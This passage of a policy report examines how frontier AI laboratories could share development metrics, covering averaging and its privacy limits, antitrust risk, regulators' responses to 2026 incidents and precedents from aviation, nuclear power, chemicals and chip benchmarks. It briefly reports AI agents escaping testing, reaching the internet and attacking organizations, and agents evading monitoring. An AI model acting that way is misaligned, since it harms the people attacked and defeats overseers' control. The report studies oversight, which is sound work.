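| B | 30% | 20% |
| C | 15% | 20% |
| D | 10% | 30% |
| E | 5% | 40% |

The published figure is

0.40 × 50 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.10 × 30 + 0.05 × 40 = 34%.

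Company B wants to know A's figure and can estimate each company's headcount from public sources. B contributed 6 of the 34 points itself, so the others contributed 28. If B is confident that the figures for C, D and E are each between 10% and 40%, it can infer that those three contributed between 3 and 12 points in total, and that A contributed between 16 and 25. Dividing by A's weight of 0.40 gives a figure for A between 40% and 62.5%.

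B learns more if fewer companies report:

| Companies that report | Published average | What B can infer about A |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 34.0% | Between 40% and 62.5% |
| A, B and C | 34.1% | Between about 42% and 54% |
| A and B | 37.1% | 50% |

A's size is part of the problem. B is uncertain about A's figure because it doesn't know the other companies' figures, and these obscure A's figure less the more researchers A has compared with them. If the body counted all five companies equally, the average would be 32%, and B could conclude only that A was at 20% or more. Equal weighting works well here because the equal and weighted averages are close. It would mislead readers if the small companies had automated much more or much less than the large ones.

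In 1996, US antitrust agencies published a useful rule of thumb for this when they described health care surveys that they would normally not challenge. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each statistic, and none could account for more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, so it no longer offers legal protection. The five companies in the example would fail the test because A and B are too large. The three founders of the planned standards authority could never pass it by themselves, since at least one of them would account for a third or more of any average.

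Changes in membership can reveal a figure even in a larger group. Suppose E joins a quarter after the others, whose figures have not changed. The average goes from 33.7% to 34.0%. Anyone who knows the headcounts can then calculate E's figure:

(34.0 − 0.95 × 33.7) / 0.05 ≈ 40%.

Rounding both averages to 34% would prevent this, because E's figure could then be anywhere from about 15% to 54%. The body could also wait until several companies had joined before updating the group.

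Delaying publication of the average makes it less useful to rivals, but also to everyone else. Between February and August, the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose by about four percentage points a month. At that rate, a three-month-old figure would be about 12 points too low. The body could avoid this by collecting current figures, telling officials immediately if any company crossed an agreed threshold, and publishing the average later. Companies that worry mainly about rivals might accept that arrangement, but those that worry mainly about regulators probably would not.

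None of these precautions prevents a company from submitting a false figure, and averaging makes a false figure harder to notice. Someone would have to check each submission before it is averaged. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House Accord's signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The signatories could have these auditors check the submissions.

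### How competition law treats an exchange between rivals

US antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts usually judge an exchange of information by its likely effects. An exchange is riskier if the market has few competitors and the information is recent, detailed and specific to each company. EU law is similar but particularly strict about rivals who tell each other their planned prices or output.

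Raw development metrics would do badly on this test because a handful of companies dominate frontier AI, and their figures would be most useful when recent and detailed. Sharing an old average compiled by an outside body is much safer. Reporting to a government is also safer, as long as officials don't pass one company's figures to another, because the company isn't making an agreement with a competitor.

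A laboratory that wants to keep its methods from the public would rather share figures privately with a few rivals, but private exchanges between competitors raise antitrust concerns. Publishing a figure usually raises fewer concerns, because customers and new competitors can use it as well. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses, they gave up some secrecy but avoided much of the legal risk of exchanging them in private.

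Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action can stop laboratories from cooperating on safety. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what kinds of coordination the law allows. That year, the regulators withdrew general guidelines from 2000 that had recognized some benefits of collaboration between competitors.

Felstead identifies several antitrust concerns, including price fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging sensitive information. The most serious for pacing is a restriction on output. If laboratories agreed to slow down and used development metrics to check compliance, they would be agreeing to delay better products, and a court could treat the agreement as a cartel even if they had an excellent safety reason for it. A limit imposed by law would carry much less risk, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than a private agreement.

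To encourage safety cooperation, Felstead suggests new guidance from regulators, or legislation modeled on existing rules for information sharing and joint research. Under the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that register a joint research venture with the government must still obey antitrust law, but if they break it, they owe only actual damages instead of three times that amount. Congress could extend similar protection to a body that collected development metrics, on condition that it never showed one company's raw figures to another.

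### What regulators did after the 2026 incidents

The incidents of summer 2026 are a partial test of whether laboratories are right to fear regulators, because OpenAI and Anthropic both made embarrassing disclosures and authorities then took action. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. Anthropic also said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

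The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry that summer. The FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change its models, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

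In Europe, both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc.

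California went furthest. On November 16, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for endangering and misleading the public.

| Authority | Companies | What it is examining or alleging | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible unfair or deceptive practices | Subpoenas and demands for testimony |
| European Commission | OpenAI and Anthropic | Security, outside evaluation and monitoring | Assessing replies; no formal investigation |
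| California | OpenAI | Unsafe testing, misleading claims and withheld information | Lawsuit |

The disclosures came before the lawsuit, the European requests and, apparently, the FTC's inquiry. But none of the authorities has accused a company of wrongdoing for admitting an incident. California's main complaint is about OpenAI's conduct. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) also accuses the company of lacking the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. According to *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026), the suit also alleges deceptive claims about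 safety.

The suit also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications, and held back details of other incidents. If California wins on this point, laboratories will have a stronger reason to answer officials fully.

Two other facts suggest that disclosure alone did not prompt action. California has not sued Anthropic, although Anthropic disclosed similar breaches. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the first European requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which suggests the AI Office wasn't writing only to companies that had admitted an incident.

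A laboratory can still lose by disclosing, even if regulators punish only conduct. Suppose an unsafe test carries a penalty of $100 million, and regulators have a 30% chance of discovering it on their own. Staying silent has an expected cost of $30 million, compared with $100 million for disclosing. To make disclosure equally attractive, regulators would have to add a penalty of about $233 million for concealment or cut the original penalty by 70% for laboratories that come forward. If the chance of discovery is 90%, an extra penalty of about $11 million is enough. OpenAI probably lost little by announcing the Hugging Face breach, because the victim could have revealed it anyway.

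Information that only the laboratory has is different, because it can become evidence against the laboratory once an enforcement agency receives it. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report that cites the complaint, says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Outsiders could hardly have counted those episodes, and the number is now part of a public lawsuit against the company. This is the best evidence so far that the fear of regulators is reasonable.

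Development metrics carry less of this risk than incident reports because no current law makes automating research an offense. None of the three authorities is known to have acted over the automation, oversight and compute figures that Anthropic published in September. But someone could later call any published figure misleading, a risk that a company avoids by not publishing. For example, if Anthropic's monitors turned out to have missed many dangerous actions, its statement that they blocked only a tiny share of agent decisions might look like false reassurance.

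Lawmakers could reduce the risk by barring agencies from using a confidentially reported metric to penalize a company, unless the company had falsified it. Regulators could still penalize a company for an unsafe test if they proved it with other evidence. The protection would probably have to cover state attorneys general as well as federal agencies, because California brought the only lawsuit among the three cases.

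## How other industries have shared safety and performance data

The aviation, nuclear, chemical and chip industries all had to deal with free riding, with very different results. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, may not use certain confidential, voluntary safety reports to punish the people who file them. Nuclear plant operators pay a joint institute to inspect them in private, chemical manufacturers follow a shared code, and chip makers check one another's test results.

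### Aviation: reports that the regulator cannot use

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA said it didn't know what to do with United's information.

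NASA and the FAA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they think endangered a flight. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes the names of people and companies, so the FAA doesn't learn who reported. A federal rule bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes (NASA, 2016). If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it may also waive the penalty for a person who reported it, unless the violation was deliberate, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

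In the earlier example of an unsafe AI test, a laboratory did better by staying silent unless regulators added a penalty for concealment. A full waiver would make that penalty unnecessary, because the laboratory would not be punished for a test it disclosed. But a laboratory that knowingly ran a dangerous test would be a poor candidate for a waiver designed for honest mistakes.

People filed 94,302 reports with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 2017, or more than 1,800 a week. AOPA traces the "sterile cockpit" rule to ASRS reports. Under this rule, crews avoid unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical stages of a flight. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it can rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when pilots come to trust the system more. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns against treating the reports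 as a statistically valid dataset. The news organization InvestigateWest found that staff read every report within three days but fully processed only 20%. Full processing involves contacting the reporter and posting a summary in the public database. The system's director said its funding had been flat since 1997.

Flight recorders fill part of the gap because they log every flight, whether or not anyone reports a problem. Since 2007, US airlines have pooled such data through a program called ASIAS, which the non-profit MITRE operates. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landing approaches, for example, with the industry's rate without seeing any other airline's figure. ASIAS is aviation's closest equivalent to a confidential aggregate of AI development metrics. Airlines give up little by taking part, since knowing how often another airline's pilots approach a runway too fast doesn't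 help a rival win passengers.

### Nuclear power: private inspections with a regulator behind them

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission concluded that the industry should set and police standards higher than the regulations required. Operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit for Congress, INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months against standards above the legal minimum. It does not release its reports or plant ratings to the public.

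INPO sent the reports to member utilities and to an insurer that the utilities sponsored. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to read them at the plant, but could not take copies or base regulatory action on them. The inspectors also had to make sure the operator had told the NRC about any significant safety issue in the reports. The regulator could therefore learn about a serious hazard without using INPO's judgment of the plant against its operator. INPO officials told GAO that publication would make staff less candid and lead utilities to aim for the legal requirements instead of excellence.

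INPO membership is voluntary, but the commentator Devanney writes that a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney also points out that American law makes nuclear operators insure one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all of them contribute if the damages from an accident at one plant exceed that plant's own insurance. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how well the others run their reactors.

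American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Utility officials gave INPO much of the credit. The increase is evidence of better reliability, since a plant that keeps breaking down can't run 90% of the time, but it is weaker evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. It also doesn't isolate INPO's effect. Industry testimony to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (2009) describes how the accident also transformed training, maintenance and regulation, and because INPO sent inspectors to every American plant, there were no uninspected plants for comparison.

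Accounts differ on why the system works. Claims Journal credits private peer review and the involvement of top executives, rather than federal authority or public embarrassment. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail, put more weight on the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the late 1990s, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. Peer pressure may usually be enough because operators know that INPO can go to the regulator when peer pressure fails.

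Private inspection also replaced some public oversight. The NRC carried out ten special inspections of plant management in 1981, but then cut these to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. GAO also found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. These were only about 6% of the notices the NRC would otherwise have issued, but in each case operators received a warning that the public could not read. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its own notices regardless. If a government relied on a private AI standards body, the public could lose access to information in the same way.

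Self-inspection by individual plants has a worse record. The Union of Concerned Scientists (1998) looked at more than 200 problems discovered in a year at the plants it monitored. The plants' internal auditors had found none of them. Workers and NRC inspectors found some, and others became obvious when equipment broke. The White House Accord's second layer, an internal team that checks whether a laboratory's controls work, could have the same weakness.

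### Chemicals: a code without penalties

The American chemical industry's reputation fell sharply in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989, the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing waste, but not by any particular amount. Companies assessed themselves each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association had never expelled a member for poor performance.

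*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced their emissions faster than other companies. The study used records from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories above a certain size must report. The records covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 to 160 were members. The study weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. It then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

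Large, well-known companies were more likely to be members, presumably because they had reputations to protect, and so were companies that polluted more than similar companies. King and Lenox suggest that the heavier polluters may have joined because membership made careless companies look careful. The AI pledges carry the same risk, since companies with very different records could all call themselves signatories of the White House commitments.

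Members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the usual variation in yearly improvement, but statistically significant. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher than in 1987 to 1989, while members' was about two points higher. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the program drew critics' attention to the companies outside it.

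The negative result is less certain than the absence of a clear benefit. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time. This removes permanent differences between companies, but the estimate then depends mainly on those that joined or left after 1990. It was still negative but no longer significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to +0.01, which leaves little room for a benefit at the company level. Results from the same method for individual facilities are compatible with a small benefit. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, or improved in areas other than toxic releases.

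King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people with no stake in a company who can measure its performance. The industry later moved in that direction. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative as saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security program included third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with helping improve the program. He also argues that effective programs discipline their members through outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation. These accounts show that the rules got stricter, but they don't measure whether members' emissions then fell faster.

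### Chips: rivals who check each other's code

Makers of AI chips once published speeds that nobody could compare. In an interview with The Next Platform (2022), Nvidia's Dave Salvator recalled a "wild west" in which companies used the same benchmark's name for different tests. Google, Baidu and three universities created MLPerf, which gave companies common rules. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of quality. Companies repeat each test several times, discard the fastest and slowest results, and average the rest. Even so, most results are accurate only to within about 5%, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*.

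MLCommons, the consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, has competitors check each other's results. Every company that submits results can see the others' results and code before the public does, and must review at least one rival's submission. A company that suspects a violation cites the offending lines of code and the rule they break. The submitters then try to agree on a remedy. If they can't, they vote, with one vote per company. A company may vote on a complaint about its own entry, because the rules rely on competing interests to balance each other.

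Companies that submit results to MLPerf risk being imitated by competitors. According to slides by MLPerf's head, David Kanter, submitters can borrow one another's training settings during the review and resubmit. The code becomes public under an open license when the results come out. Companies accept this because a fast, verified time helps them sell chips. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who skips the review to label a result "unverified". A company that misuses results has three business days to take the material down, and MLCommons can name the company publicly or bar it from future rounds.

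insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) lists 20 participating organizations for the November 2025 round. The June 2026 round had 24, with results for 95 systems (MLCommons, 2026). Google took part in June but not in November. Companies also choose which tests to enter. In June, Nvidia's chips appeared in all seven training benchmarks, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, while AMD entered three, according to *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026).

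The rules make selective disclosure easy. Submitters see a summary of everyone's results on the day they submit, and can withdraw some or all of their own almost three weeks later. Because the review is confidential, outsiders may never learn that a company took part and lost. The analyst site xpu.pub (2024) says incomplete submissions may indicate scarce resources or uncompetitive hardware. Both explanations are plausible, since The Next Platform described the expense of running the tests as daunting. A skeptical buyer therefore can't be sure that missing results mean a slow chip, so companies face less pressure to disclose than the unravelling argument implies.

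Staying out of a shared benchmark doesn't seem to ruin a company. The chip maker Cerebras has long avoided MLPerf, and the blog 10 Years From Now argues that this made it harder to convince customers. Yet Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year's Biggest IPO* (2026) reports that Cerebras was worth $67 billion after its first day of trading in May 2026. A company that stays out may still end up in the rankings, because a rival can buy its chips and test them. In 2022, Nvidia submitted results for Intel processors when Intel had not taken part.

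### What carries over to AI laboratories

| | Who bore the cost of disclosure | Who checked | What happened to those who stayed out | Could rivals exploit the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports | Mainly the FAA, which funds the system | NASA analysts | They got no protection from penalties | Hardly, because reports describe hazards and omit names |
| INPO | Plant operators | INPO, with the NRC behind it | They would have struggled to get insurance | Little, because regulation limited competition |
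| Responsible Care | Members, which chose how much to do | At first, nobody outside the company | They could not join the trade association, but cleaned up at least as fast | Little, because emissions were already public |
| MLPerf | Submitters, which pay for the tests and reveal code | Rival submitters | Buyers might suspect weak chips | Yes, the rules let them reuse code and settings |

MLPerf is the best precedent for making figures comparable. The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic have the same problem as the chip speeds Salvator complained about. If the laboratories agreed on a common test, their engineers could check one another's scoring code without seeing how anyone trained a model. MLPerf also lets a company submit a "preview" of a coming system, but MLCommons invalidates the result if the finished product doesn't match it, usually by the next round. A similar rule could require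 laboratories to confirm an unreleased model's score once the model is public.

INPO's example suggests a way to make inspections of AI laboratories routine. METR needed Anthropic's invitation and could not insist on returning, whereas a nuclear operator that refused an INPO inspection would have had to justify the refusal to its insurer. Insurers of AI laboratories could make regular inspections a condition of coverage. The small number of frontier laboratories also helps, because their executives would find it hard to ignore a poor report that their peers had seen.

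NASA's aviation safety system collects reports from individuals, so it doesn't depend on agreement between competing companies. An AI version could accept reports from laboratory employees about agents that evaded monitoring or reviewers who approved code they had not read. But anonymity could be harder to protect than in aviation, where a pilot is one of thousands. A description of an unusual training run might identify the laboratory, and perhaps the employee, even without names. The reports would also be anecdotal, so they could show that oversight is failing but not how much research AI performs.

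### Where the analogies fail

None of the four industries shares figures that show where its companies' research is heading. Airlines and nuclear operators share information about hazards, and MLPerf's participants share performance results, mostly for products they already sell. A chip maker reveals how it ran a standard model but keeps its next chip design secret. Rivals would learn much more from a laboratory's compute distribution or the evidence behind METR's assessment. The precedents therefore provide better support for sharing incidents, inspection findings and standardized scores than for sharing the most sensitive metrics.

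Competition is another difference. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition between nuclear companies, so an operator lost little by helping another improve. AI laboratories compete for the same customers, staff and investors. Chip makers also compete with one another and still share code, but only for tests they expect to do well in.

AI also changes faster than INPO's inspection schedule allowed for. An inspector on a 17-month cycle who visited Anthropic in February 2026 would not have returned until July 2027, long after the jump in Claude's share of the company's research. MLPerf has two training rounds a year, but a new benchmark takes about 28 weeks to prepare, so a new automation metric could be out of date before laboratories first reported it.

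The aviation, nuclear power and chemical industries each acted after an accident that the whole industry had reason to fear would happen again. The policy researcher Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public thinks lack self-control or are inherently unsafe. AI laboratories may be acquiring that reputation. But the Hugging Face break-in did not halt the AI industry's growth the way Three Mile Island halted nuclear development, and OpenAI's competitors did not have to bear the consequences.

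Shared liability could give laboratories some of the same motive to monitor each other that a shared disaster would. Suppose five laboratories had to split the cost of a $10 billion accident at any one of them. Cutting one laboratory's risk by a single percentage point would then save each of the others an expected $20 million, which would give them a reason to insist on inspections. But they would mainly want to know about accident risk, and might still prefer to keep the speed of their research secret.

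The evidence for the successes, INPO and aviation, is also weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's disappointing results. King and Lenox could compare Responsible Care's members with non-members because the law already required both to report emissions in the same way. INPO and aviation have long records but no comparable control group. Testing an AI pledge as rigorously would require the same development metric from laboratories inside and outside the pledge, before and after it began. No two laboratories have yet published such a metric on a common basis.
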